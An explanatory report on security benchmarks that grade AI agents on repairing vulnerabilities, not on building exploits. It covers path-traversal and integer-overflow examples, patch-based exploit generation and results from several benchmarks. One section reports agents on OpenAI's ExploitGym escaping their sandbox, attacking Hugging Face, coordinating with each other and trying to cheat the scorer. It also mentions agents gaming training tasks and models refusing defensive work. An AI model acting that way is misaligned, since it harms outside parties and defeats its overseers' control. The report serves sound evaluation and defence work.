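# Benchmarks for AI agents that find and repair software vulnerabilities without building exploits

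## What does it mean to repair a vulnerability without building an exploit?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for grading them, used to compare AI models. Some security benchmarks give an AI system the source code of real software and ask it to find and repair a security flaw. They grade the repaired program and do not require a working attack. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) reports that most security evaluations of AI have instead measured offence: solving hacking puzzles, breaking into applications and reproducing known flaws.

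### One flaw in three places

The same paper illustrates the defender's problem with a file server that keeps its public files in the folder `/srv/shared`. The server has three handlers, each a piece of code that answers one kind of request. One downloads a file, another shows a preview, and the third packs files into an archive. All three take a file name from the visitor and attach it to the folder's path. A request for `report.pdf` opens `/srv/shared/report.pdf`, but a request for `../../etc/passwd` opens `/srv/shared/../../etc/passwd`. The operating system reads each `..` as "go up one folder", so the visitor receives `/etc/passwd`, the machine's list of user accounts.

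A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets someone do what the program's owner did not intend to allow. The US government's National Vulnerability Database's *Vulnerabilities* (2022) defines it more formally as a weakness in the logic of software or hardware that, when exploited, harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. The flaw in the file server harms confidentiality.

Engineers can use two public lists to discuss such flaws. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a catalogue of known vulnerabilities in particular products. Each identifier refers to one specific vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Terminology*. If someone reports the file server's flaw and it is accepted into the catalogue, it gets a CVE identifier. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness that can occur in any product. The file server's type is path traversal, which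 MITRE's *CWE-22* describes as a program building a path from outside input without neutralising elements such as `..` that lead out of the permitted folder.

One CWE covers many CVEs. *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025), from the non-profit software security foundation OWASP, drew on about 175,000 CVE records spread over 643 CWEs, an average of about 270 records per CWE. This list, known as the OWASP Top 10, groups 248 CWEs into ten broad categories of risk. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A01:2025* lists path traversal under Broken Access Control, the first of the ten categories. OWASP prefers categories to single CWEs partly because different testers file the same fault under different CWEs.

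According to OWASP, human testers tend to list a vulnerability once, however often it recurs in an application, while automated tools list every instance. The three handlers could therefore appear as one finding or three, but the defender has to fix the vulnerability in all of them.

Benchmark authors use the ten OWASP categories as a rough measure of breadth, but the categories omit many weaknesses. Of the 185 CWEs in the benchmark by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues, 71 fall outside all ten categories, including most memory-safety weaknesses, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not access.

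### Find, reproduce, patch, check

An engineer first finds the flaw in the file server by reading the download handler and seeing that it uses the visitor's file name without checking it. She then searches for other code that does the same. To reproduce the flaw, she puts a harmless test file just outside the shared folder and sends a request for `../test.txt`. If the server returns the file, the flaw is real. Her request is a proof of concept (PoC), an input that shows a vulnerability is present and gains the sender nothing more.

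Then she writes a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw, and checks it. Checking is a separate step because plausible patches can fail. MITRE gives the example of a filter that deletes only the first `../` from the input. If an attacker sent `../../../etc/passwd` to the file server, the filter would remove one `../`, but the other two would be enough to reach `/etc/passwd`. A sounder patch resolves the full path with a function such as `realpath()`, then refuses anything outside `/srv/shared`. Even that patch fails if the engineer applies it to the download handler and forgets the archive. Disabling downloads would stop the attack, but it would also remove the service the server exists to provide.

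*CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same sequence as the life cycle of a vulnerability: discovery, PoC generation and remediation. An attacker also goes through the first two stages, but needs only one of the three handlers. Instead of patching it, he builds a working exploit, an attack that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as data or control of a machine. This is easy for the file server, because he only has to request a more valuable file. It can be much harder for a memory flaw, because turning an input that crashes a program into one that takes control of it usually requires much more work.

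Engineers find many memory flaws by fuzzing, or feeding a program large numbers of random and unusual inputs. They compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks and stops the program with a report when one fails. If the preview handler copied file names into a space of 64 characters without checking their length, a fuzzer might soon send a longer name, and the sanitizer would report where the overflow happened. That name would serve as the PoC.

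Path traversal normally triggers no such report, because the server returns the wrong file and keeps running. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that logic flaws, injection flaws and web security issues do not set off sanitizers, so a benchmark that covers them needs another way to tell success from failure.

Researchers use these terms more loosely. Shi and colleagues count as PoCs both inputs that cause crashes and inputs that "demonstrably exploit vulnerabilities", which makes it harder to distinguish a PoC from an exploit. The narrower sense of PoC is more useful here because the argument for leaving exploits out of a test depends on that distinction.

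### Agents and their graders

An agent is a model that uses tools in a series of steps, and a harness is the software that provides the tools and runs the model. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes a harness as typically letting the model run commands and edit files, and sometimes browse the web. The harness returns the result of each action to the model and stops when the model signals that it is finished or uses up its budget. A typical patching task includes a description of the bug and the code from before the fix. Some tasks also include a PoC or build instructions.

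When the agent stops, a program called the verifier grades the patch. It normally runs two kinds of check. An attack test is an input or script, written by the benchmark's authors, that succeeds only while the vulnerability remains. A functionality test checks that the program still does its legitimate work. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues write the result as

R = S × F

where S is 1 if the patch blocks all the attack tests and 0 otherwise, and F is 1 if all the functionality tests pass and 0 otherwise. A patch that closes two of the three handlers has S = 0 and fails. Switching off the server's downloads gives S = 1 and F = 0, and fails too. Multiplication leaves no partial credit.

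An agent's results vary between attempts, so evaluators often run each task several times. Pass@1 is the average share of attempts that pass, and pass@4 is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in four attempts. For example, an agent might repair the file server in two of four attempts, a second program in all four, and a third in none. On this three-task benchmark, its pass@1 is 50% and its pass@4 is 67%.

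- Pass@1 = (2/4 + 4/4 + 0/4) / 3 = 50%
- Pass@4 = 2/3, or about 67%

The higher figure is relevant to a user who can recognise the good patch among four, while pass@1 is relevant to one who has to accept the first patch.

### Who writes the attack

A repair benchmark usually contains attacks. For each of their tasks, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues wrote what they call exploits, which trigger the vulnerability, and the verifier runs these against the patched code. They are attack tests in the sense above, and the agent does not have to write them. An agent with a command line may well send a `../` request to its own copy of the file server to check its patch, as a careful engineer would, but it earns no credit for this.

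"Without building an exploit" is therefore a description of the agent's assignment. The possible assignments fall into an order, according to how close the agent's own work comes to an attack:

| Demand | What the agent receives | What the agent must produce | On the file server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch only | The code, perhaps with a description of the system or the flaw | A patch | Close all three handlers |
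| Patch with a PoC supplied | The code and an input that shows the vulnerability | A patch | Start from a given `../` request and close all three handlers |
| Write a PoC and patch | The code | A PoC and a patch | Fetch a harmless file from outside the folder, then close all three handlers |
| Build a working exploit | The code or a running program, often with a description of the flaw | An attack that gains something | Steal a file of value |

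This report covers the first three demands. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, sets the same limit for its Cyber Index, which tests models on reproducing and patching vulnerabilities but doesn't require a working exploit.

The order of the rows is a poor guide to difficulty. A supplied PoC makes repair easier because it points the agent towards the faulty code. An agent that starts with only the code may face a much harder search, even though it doesn't have to produce an attack. Papers also use different names for these settings. In the setting that Shi and colleagues call "patch-only", the agent is given a PoC, so the setting belongs in the second row of the table. Their end-to-end setting requires the agent to write the PoC itself, so it belongs in the third.

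### From program repair to security benchmarks

Researchers were using tests to grade automatic repairs before language models could write code. *Automatic Software Repair* (2018), a bibliography of the field, traces the idea to the mid-1990s, when Stumptner and Wotawa proposed automatic repair for a toy programming language, with test cases as the specification. GenProg, a system from the University of Virginia, later applied test-based repair to large C programs. It searched for a change that would make a failing test pass without breaking the tests that already passed. Similarly, attack tests check that a patch stops the attack, and functionality tests check that the program still works.

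In its largest evaluation, GenProg reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. According to *Dynamic Analysis can be Improved with Automatic Test Suite Refactoring* (2015), a later examination found that only 2 of the 55 fixes were correct and attributed the other failures to weak tests and problems with the experiment.

With language models, researchers extended the method to whole repositories. *SWE-bench* (2023) tests whether a model can edit code to resolve a reported issue, using 2,294 problems from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub. According to the survey *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), each problem comes from a change that the project's developers had accepted, with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. A model's patch succeeds if it makes those tests pass. Claude 2, the best model in the first evaluation, solved 1.96% of the problems. Versions for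 other programming languages and for longer tasks followed.

Those benchmarks tested general software engineering. Meta (2025) argued that they did not address the difficulties of vulnerabilities found by fuzzing, and released AutoPatchBench in April 2025 to fill the gap. Help Net Security's *AutoPatchBench* (2025) reported that the benchmark contains 136 real C and C++ bugs with verified fixes. Google had already tried language models on crashes from fuzzing and, according to Meta, fixed 15% of the cases in a private dataset.

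Two benchmarks from June 2025 added writing PoCs to the agent's work. *SEC-bench* (2025) had agents write PoCs and patch vulnerabilities as separate tasks, using 200 CVEs. The best results at the time were 18.0% for PoCs and 34.0% for patches. *CyberGym* (2025) was larger, with 1,507 tasks from 188 projects, but its main task required only a PoC. The agent read a description of a known vulnerability and had to write an input that reproduced it.

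*PATCHEVAL* (2025) followed in November with vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python, and its results show why it matters that a verifier runs unit tests as well as the PoC. Given the location of each flaw, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 58 patches that stopped the PoC, and 52 of them also passed the unit tests. A verifier that ran only the PoC would have counted the other six as repairs.

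## Why leave exploit construction out of the test?

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues argue for repair benchmarks on grounds of measurement. An attack proves itself, because a stolen file or a crashed program is its own evidence. A repair does not, so attack is easier to test. Another argument for the same design concerns misuse:

1. Attackers and defenders both need to find the flaw.
2. A working exploit then helps an attacker most and the software's owner least.
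3. A test that asks for exploits leaves behind tasks, tools and transcripts that are useful for attack, and evaluators often run it with the model's safeguards reduced.
4. So a repair test can guide defenders at a lower risk of misuse.

Finding flaws is dual-use, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. The argument for leaving out exploit construction is only that a test without it gives attackers no further help. How much risk this avoids depends on how far a finding is from a working exploit, and on whether repair also helps attackers.

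### Finding serves both sides

One reply to worries about agents finding vulnerabilities is that a system's owner has a head start over attackers. *DeepsecBench* (Ubl and Dodds, 2026), a benchmark from the web-hosting company Vercel, scores models on finding vulnerabilities in application code. Ubl and Dodds argue that defenders can see the source, architecture and history of their own system, while attackers have to probe it from outside. If the file server's code is private, the owner's agent can read all three handlers, but an outsider has to guess that they exist. This advantage disappears for open-source software, which anyone can read. DeepsecBench and most of the repair benchmarks described so far use open-source projects.

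*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method of finding vulnerabilities that depends little on who is searching. Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic released to a limited group of companies and open-source developers in April 2026. The researchers put a project and its source code in an isolated container and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph asking it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, ran the program to check suspected vulnerabilities, and wrote a report with a PoC. An attacker with the same access could have used the same prompt.

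The researchers reported thousands of vulnerabilities they believed were of high or critical severity. When the post appeared, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities. Until a fix reaches users, a finding is as useful to an attacker as to a defender.

Carlini and colleagues answer with the history of fuzzing. When engineers first used fuzzers on a large scale, some people feared that attackers would use them to find more flaws. Attackers did, but fuzzers still became a standard defensive tool. The researchers expect language models to favour defenders in the long run too, because developers can search code before they release it, but they accept that attackers could gain in the short term. The comparison is encouraging, but it is imperfect because a fuzzer only produces a crash and a person must do the rest of the work, whereas an agent can continue from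 the crash towards an attack.

Benchmark designers could reduce the dual-use part of a repair test by telling the agent where the flaw is. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that this skips auditing, which is a large part of real defensive work. Including auditing makes a repair test more realistic, but the test then measures more of the skill that attackers also want.

### How far is a finding from an attack?

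For the file server, the distance is one file name. Three of the vulnerabilities that Carlini and colleagues describe show how much the distance varies elsewhere.

The first was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It let a remote attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that answered ordinary network connections. The input that causes the crash is a PoC, but it is already a working attack for someone who wants the machine offline. In FFmpeg, a widely used video library, Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw that also caused a crash, but the researchers thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. The third flaw was in software that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The model could corrupt memory it should not have reached but failed to build a working exploit. A rule against building exploits would have kept almost nothing from an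 attacker in the OpenBSD case, but a good deal in the other two.

The distance between a finding and an attack also depends on who can write exploits. When few people had the expertise, a list of findings was of limited use to most criminals. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had built 181 working exploits from flaws in the Firefox browser, in an experiment where Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic engineers without formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and found a working exploit in the morning. An attacker with such a model can give it a finding and have it write the exploit, so leaving exploit construction out of a test keeps less from attackers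 than it once did.

The claim that exploits help owners little is strongest for the repair itself. The engineer who fetched `../test.txt` already knows which check is missing, so stealing a password file would teach her nothing more about how to write the patch.

Exploits are more useful than crash reports for deciding what to patch first. A working exploit shows that an attacker could take control of the program, which a crash report leaves open. *Automatic Exploit Generation* (Avgerinos, Cha and colleagues, 2014) gives the purpose of the research as identifying the security-critical bugs so that developers can fix them first.

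Much of this ranking needs only a PoC, which the second and third kinds of repair test allow. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Patch-to-PoC* that reproducing a vulnerability helps defenders work out which versions of a program are affected and which repairs are urgent. Reviewers can also rate severity by reading a report. Security contractors working for Anthropic checked 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases, and to within one level in 98%. This suggests that a team can sort most of its findings without attacking anything, although the agreement does not prove that either the contractors or the model were right about what an attacker could do.

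A team with five findings can patch them all without asking which are exploitable, but a team with thousands, as Anthropic had, may leave a dangerous flaw open for months if it ranks them wrongly. Working exploits have some defensive value for a team with that many findings, so "least" in the argument should not be read as "none".

### What a patch gives away

A patch is supposed to be the purely defensive product, but it also tells attackers where the flaw was. In 2008 Brumley, Poosankam and colleagues, in *Automatic Patch-Based Exploit Generation is Possible*, showed that a program could make use of this automatically. They started with a vulnerable program P and its patched version P′, and looked for an input x such that

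φ(P(x)) = unsafe and φ(P′(x)) = safe

where φ is a rule that classifies what the program does as safe or unsafe. The input triggers the flaw in the old version and not in the new one.

Developers often repair a flaw by adding a check, and the method relies on this. One example is a program that reads a number, adds 2 if it is even or 3 if it is odd, and reserves that much memory. The computer stores the number in 32 bits, so a result that reaches 2³² wraps round to zero. Given a very large input, the program therefore reserves very little memory and later writes past the end of it. The patch adds one line that rejects the result unless it is greater than the input.

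Only three inputs fail that check: 2³² − 3, 2³² − 2 and 2³² − 1. A fuzzer choosing numbers at random would hit one of them about once in 1.4 billion tries, but someone with the patch can calculate them. The researchers' system compared the patched and unpatched versions to find the added check, wrote the conditions for reaching and failing it as a formula, and used a solver to find an input that met them. It then ran the unpatched program on that input to confirm that the flaw was real.

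The system succeeded on five Microsoft programs, usually within a few minutes and once in under 30 seconds. It worked from the compiled programs, without their source code. At the time, it took about 24 hours for 80% of observed machines to check Windows Update for a new patch, according to a measurement the researchers cite. An attacker who received the patch early could therefore attack machines that did not yet have it.

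Errata Security's blog post *Automatic patch-based exploit generation* (April 2008) objected to the paper's title. It argued that the researchers had automated just one of the many steps towards a working exploit, and only in certain cases. The objection is fair, because Brumley and colleagues counted any input that broke their safety rule as an exploit, which is close to what a PoC means here. Their method also required a patch that added a check, so it could not have handled one that simply made the memory area larger.

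Language models have removed some of those limits. Pu and colleagues gave an agent only the commit (the recorded code change) that fixed a vulnerability in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Their software built the version of the kernel from one commit earlier and started it in a virtual machine. The agent, which had no internet access, then read the code, wrote small programs to trigger the flaw, ran them and revised them based on the results.

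The researchers tried this on 100 vulnerabilities from a Google programme that pays people to demonstrate attacks on the kernel. With GPT-5.1 Codex Max, the agent reproduced 56 in a single run each, averaging $4 and 19 minutes per attempt. Repeated runs on the failures raised the total to 64. The success rate stayed above 50% for flaws reported after the model's training data ended, so the results probably didn't come only from memorised attacks. The researchers also read the successful runs to confirm that the right flaw caused each crash.

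Two features of the experiment limit what it implies. The 100 flaws were already known to be exploitable, whereas an attacker reading ordinary kernel commits does not know which ones fix exploitable flaws. The agent also produced only PoCs that cause crashes and did not do the harder work of gaining control. But attackers have plenty of time for that work. Pu and colleagues report that a kernel fix often takes dozens of days to reach the versions people run, and sometimes more than half a year. *PoCEvolve* (2026), which also generates PoCs from fixing commits alone, reports that this situation is common.

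An incomplete patch is even worse. If it misses the file server's archive handler, anyone who reads the patch can learn the type of flaw while a copy of it remains unfixed.

None of this makes a repair benchmark dangerous in itself. A benchmark built on old CVEs uses fixes that developers have already published, and one built on injected vulnerabilities uses flaws that exist in no released product. The risk arises when someone repairs live software, whether a person or an agent writes the patch. Leaving the flaw open is no safer once other people can find it. Brumley and colleagues concluded that vendors should rethink how they distribute patches, so that fewer machines wait while others already have the fix. The kernel experiment does weaken the idea that repair and attack use separate skills, because its agent read code, understood a flaw and wrote a PoC, all of which some repair benchmarks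 also reward.

### Can a developer train for defence alone?

Companies train models to do well on the skills they measure, so a benchmark can influence what models learn. If training on repair improved attack skill just as much, leaving exploit construction out of the test would protect less than it appears to.

Anthropic tried to favour defence when training Claude Sonnet 4.5. The company's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) describes how a small research team worked to make the model better at finding vulnerabilities in code, patching them, and testing for weaknesses in simulated security infrastructure. The team deliberately avoided improvements that clearly favour offence, such as advanced exploitation and writing malware.

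The model's scores on offensive tests rose anyway. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles taken from competitions, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5% when given ten attempts at each. Sonnet 3.7, released in February of the same year, had solved 35.9%. With 30 attempts per task and no limit on cost, Sonnet 4.5 also reproduced known vulnerabilities in 66.7% of the programs in CyberGym. It did less well at patching. In a preliminary experiment, Claude compared its own patches with human-written ones and judged 15% of them equivalent, although Anthropic noted that this method rejects correct patches that take a different approach.

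These figures do not show that defensive training caused the offensive gains. Anthropic compared Sonnet 4.5 with earlier models, not with a version of Sonnet 4.5 that lacked the defensive training. The company also described Claude's skill at hacking puzzles as a by-product of making a generally useful assistant.

Anthropic put this more strongly six months later in its account of Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to build exploits, and that the ability came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at patching. If this is right, a developer cannot keep exploit skill out of a model just by leaving exploits out of its training.

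When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 later in April 2026, it said it had experimented during training with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities. It also added safeguards that detect and block high-risk requests, and set up a programme through which security professionals could apply to use the model for legitimate work. Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview at cyber tasks, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison does not show whether the experiment worked or how much less useful it made the model to defenders.

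For anyone worried about misuse, a repair benchmark is still a better training target than an exploit benchmark. Training on exploit tasks directly rewards exploitation, whereas training on repair tasks improves it at most as a side effect. Anthropic's experience suggests that general progress in models may bring much of that improvement anyway.

### What happened when a test asked for exploits

In July 2026, OpenAI ran several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to exploit known software vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company did not apply the full safeguards it uses for its public products. The agents escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI said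 no person had directed these actions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives an outside account in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the benchmark's scorer worked so that they could cheat it. To read more than a thousand very long transcripts, the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

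The incident supports the claim that exploit tests carry their own risks. OpenAI had given capable agents the task of breaking into software, with fewer safeguards than usual, and they broke into software outside the test. In its technical report, OpenAI concluded that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. This is the company's own judgement about a hypothetical case, and guardrails that detect an attack may not stop it.

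Other causes had less to do with exploits. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. METR found that the agents involved had usually been given impossible tasks, because the specified flaw could not be exploited. OpenAI also found agents cheating on ordinary programming tasks during training. One agent told to recreate a software package used an unknown vulnerability in its testing interface to copy the original. A repair benchmark with impossible tasks and poor isolation could give a persistent agent similar reasons to look for the grader.

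Repair tests therefore need strong isolation too. They have less need for reduced safeguards, because an evaluator can test the model as its customers would use it. With their usual safeguards, though, some models also decline defensive work. Ubl and Dodds left Claude Fable 5 out of their results for that reason and planned to add versions cleared for security work, so even a defensive benchmark can create demand for models with fewer restrictions.

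Repair benchmarks also publish some attack material. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues released 100 tasks with their attack tests, along with 4,400 records of agents attempting them. The attacks target flaws that the researchers injected into copies of real projects, so they should not work against the released software. Someone could still study the attacks, or use the tasks to train a model to find flaws. An exploit benchmark would add records of agents using flaws to take control of a machine, which are harder to find elsewhere and more useful to an attacker.

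### Why laboratories and governments still test exploits

OpenAI runs exploit tests to learn what its models can do and to decide which safeguards they need before release. The risk thresholds behind such decisions concern whether a model would let someone break into systems they otherwise could not, which a repair score does not measure.

A repair score, whether low or high, does not show how well an agent can exploit flaws. An agent that repairs only one of the file server's handlers scores zero, even though it has found everything an attacker needs. Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 much better at fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a repair test alone would not have revealed that Mythos Preview could do both.

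Evaluators also have a reason to reduce safeguards when they run exploit tests. An attacker who got around a filter would have access to the model's underlying ability, so evaluators need to measure that ability, and they can't if the filter blocks the model's attempts. But reducing safeguards makes it more serious if the test environment's isolation fails.

Governments also directly test how well AI models can attack. The UK's AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber capabilities since 2023, first with chat questions, then with hacking puzzles, and later with simulated multi-stage attacks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the institute's evaluators directed it to and gave it access. In the United States, federal agencies had until 1 August 2026 to set up a classified process for benchmarking the most advanced models, according to Axios'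 *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*.

The same article describes pressure to make exploit tests more realistic. In June 2026, Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers and governments, released a benchmark that includes taking control of remote machines and reaching restricted networks. David Slater, a co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that existing tests were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells AI-run attack testing, so he has an interest in that view, but he also described a practical obstacle, which is that models increasingly try to escape the isolated environments used to test them.

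Exploit tests are therefore becoming harder to run safely while laboratories and governments still depend on them. A company choosing a model to audit its file server does not need such tests. It can compare candidates using a repair benchmark, or an index such as that of Artificial Analysis, which does not require a working exploit, without running attacks or collecting records of them. This lowers the risk of testing but does not make the models any less capable of attack.

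## Do agents that repair well also exploit well?

If agents that repaired well always exploited well too, laboratories could use repair scores in place of exploit scores and would have less need to run exploit tests. Otherwise, each skill needs its own test. Results from two studies that measured both skills seem to conflict. Commercial coding tools repaired far more flaws than they exploited in BountyBench, while the top agent in EVMbench exploited a much larger share than it repaired.

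### BountyBench

Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *BountyBench*, took 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems. All 40 came from bug bounty programmes, in which organisations pay outsiders for reporting flaws, and the rewards ranged from $10 to $30,485. Each flaw appears in three tasks:

- **Detect:** the agent receives the code, finds a flaw without help, and writes an attack that works on the current version but fails on a patched one.
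- **Exploit:** the agent receives the bug report and the script that will judge its attack, and writes an attack that satisfies the script.
- **Patch:** the agent receives details of the flaw and changes the code so that the researchers' own attack fails and the functionality tests still pass.

For eight of the 40 flaws, the attack only has to make a program crash or hang, which is closer to a PoC than to a working exploit. Agents had up to three attempts at each task, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

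| Harness | Model | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | o3 | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom | o3 | 37.5% | 35.0% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Codex CLI (OpenAI) | o4-mini | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Custom | GPT-4.1 | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom | DeepSeek-R1 | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.0% | 45.0% |

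Newer models have long since overtaken all of these, so the scores are out of date. Comparing harnesses is still useful, because two of the models were tested in both a commercial coding tool and the researchers' custom harness. In Codex CLI, o3 scored 42.5 points higher on repair than on exploitation, but in the custom harness it scored 2.5 points lower on repair. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30 points higher on repair in a commercial tool and 7.5 points lower in the custom harness. The models alone therefore cannot explain the large gap in favour of repair.

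The coding tools have special commands for editing files, and Codex CLI checks that a patch is well formed before applying it. The custom agents had to type raw shell commands, and GPT-4.1 spent much of one task trying to apply its own patch. The custom agents were also limited to 50 calls to the model, while the coding tools had no such limit, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of better tools from the effect of allowing more calls.

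Part of the difference came from patches that stopped the attack but broke the program. Claude Code stopped the attack in all 40 Patch tasks, but five of its patches broke the program, leaving 35 successful repairs. The custom Claude agent stopped 34 attacks, but ten of those patches broke the program, leaving 24. The custom agent's six missed attacks and five additional broken programs account for the gap of 11 repairs.

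Refusals might explain some of the gap for Codex CLI, which refused 14.1% of the time with o3 and 11.2% with o4-mini. Zhang and colleagues don't break the refusals down by task, but a model seems more likely to refuse to write an attack than a patch. The researchers found no refusals in Claude Code's runs, so refusals can't explain its 30-point gap.

The tasks also differ in difficulty. A patch has to withstand only one attack, so a repair that closed one of the file server's three handlers could pass if the test used that handler. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that testing each flaw with more attacks would give more confidence in the patches. The Exploit task is easier in a different way, because the agent can run the judging script before it submits. With only 40 flaws, each one changes an agent's score by 2.5 points, and no difference between agents on Exploit was statistically significant.

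### EVMbench

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that can hold and transfer money. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a benchmark built with the crypto investment firm Paradigm. It uses smart contract flaws drawn from 40 security audits. In Detect mode, agents write a report, which a grader compares with the human auditors' findings. In Patch mode, they edit the contracts and pass by the same rule as in BountyBench. In Exploit mode, they try to drain money from contracts on a private test blockchain.

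According to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*, the benchmark launched in February 2026 with 120 smart contract flaws, and GPT-5.3-Codex exploited 72% and fixed 41.5%. OpenAI instead reports 117 flaws and an exploitation rate of 71.0%. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, exploited 33.3%.

OpenAI explains the gap by saying that an attacking agent has a clear goal and can keep trying until the money is gone, whereas a repairing agent has to remove a subtle flaw without damaging anything else. The results with hints suggest instead that most of the difficulty in repair was finding the flaw. The Decoder reports that when agents received hints about where the flaw was, exploitation rose from 63% to 96% and repair from 39% to 94%, which narrowed the gap from 24 points to two. Agents that can repair 94% of flaws with a hint can't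 have much trouble keeping contracts working.

This also removes much of the conflict with BountyBench, where the Patch task begins with details of the flaw. EVMbench agents with hints repaired about as large a share of flaws as the best BountyBench agents. But the hints may also give away part of the repair. Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, describe how GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of flaws after a hint identified the broken mechanism.

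Without hints, both kinds of agent had to find the flaw themselves, so it is less obvious why this held back repair more. One possible reason is that they faced different flaws. Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security* counts 45 flaws in Patch and 24 in Exploit. Flaws that let someone drain a contract may be easier to notice than the rest. A successful attack also confirms that the agent has found a real flaw, which a repair does not.

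The exploit scores are also unstable. Peng and colleagues reran the Exploit tasks with 15 combinations of model, harness and settings. GPT-5.3-Codex scored between 41% and 50%, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 61.1%. The tasks cover 24 flaws, so each is worth about four percentage points. OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of the dataset and judged that at least four flaws rated as highly severe could not be exploited. It does not specify which modes used those four, though OpenAI had said that it checked the flaws in Patch for exploitability.

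Peng and colleagues then tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases that could be graded, but none of the 110 exploitation attempts by five agents made a profit. Exploitation was harder than in EVMbench because the agents worked on a copy of the real blockchain, with all the other contracts that the target depended on. The researchers did not test repair, arguing that EVMbench's results show that repair depends mostly on finding the flaw.

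### Ranking agents on both skills

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that argument. Its tasks come from 541 real attacks on smart contracts, with 200 used for exploitation and 94 for repair. The repair set is smaller mainly because most contracts cannot be changed once they are on the blockchain. Both the exploiting and repairing agents were told which function was at fault and what type of flaw it had, but only the repairing agent received the record of the original attack. Even so, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 43.7% on exploitation and only 23.4% on repair.

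Strict grading of repairs probably explains much of this. The grader replays the original attack, which must fail, and then the contract's past legitimate transactions, which must all succeed. Gemini 3.1 Pro's patches stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but passed in full in only 1.1%. Exploits, by contrast, earn partial credit based on how much of the original attacker's profit the agent obtains.

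These differences matter less for comparing the agents' rankings, since every agent faces the same two graders. A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, with 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones. The scores that Huang and colleagues published give a rank correlation of 0.95 between exploitation and repair for nine agents. The paper gives two conflicting repair scores for a tenth, Codex with GPT-5.2, which ranked higher on repair than on exploitation. Including it lowers the correlation to 0.89 or 0.62, depending on which score is right.

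The same calculation gives only 0.13 for all eight BountyBench agents and 0.71 for the five that shared the custom harness. Five agents is a very small sample, but the pattern fits the earlier comparison in that a better model tends to improve both skills, while a coding tool can improve repair a great deal and exploitation hardly at all.

Agents that repair well usually exploit well too, as long as their harnesses are similar. Much of the correlation comes from weak models that are poor at everything. The four best exploiters in CyberChainBench score within about six points of one another on each task, so the correlation is little help in choosing between strong models. It also can't be used to convert a repair score into an exploit score.

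### Epoch AI's index of attack skill

An exploit score may also rise faster than an agent's ability to find flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, examined this for Claude Mythos Preview in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, the Cyber-ECI. Most of them test models on exploits, hacking puzzles or attacks on simulated networks. None measures repair, and the only explicitly defensive one tests whether models can write rules for detecting attacks.

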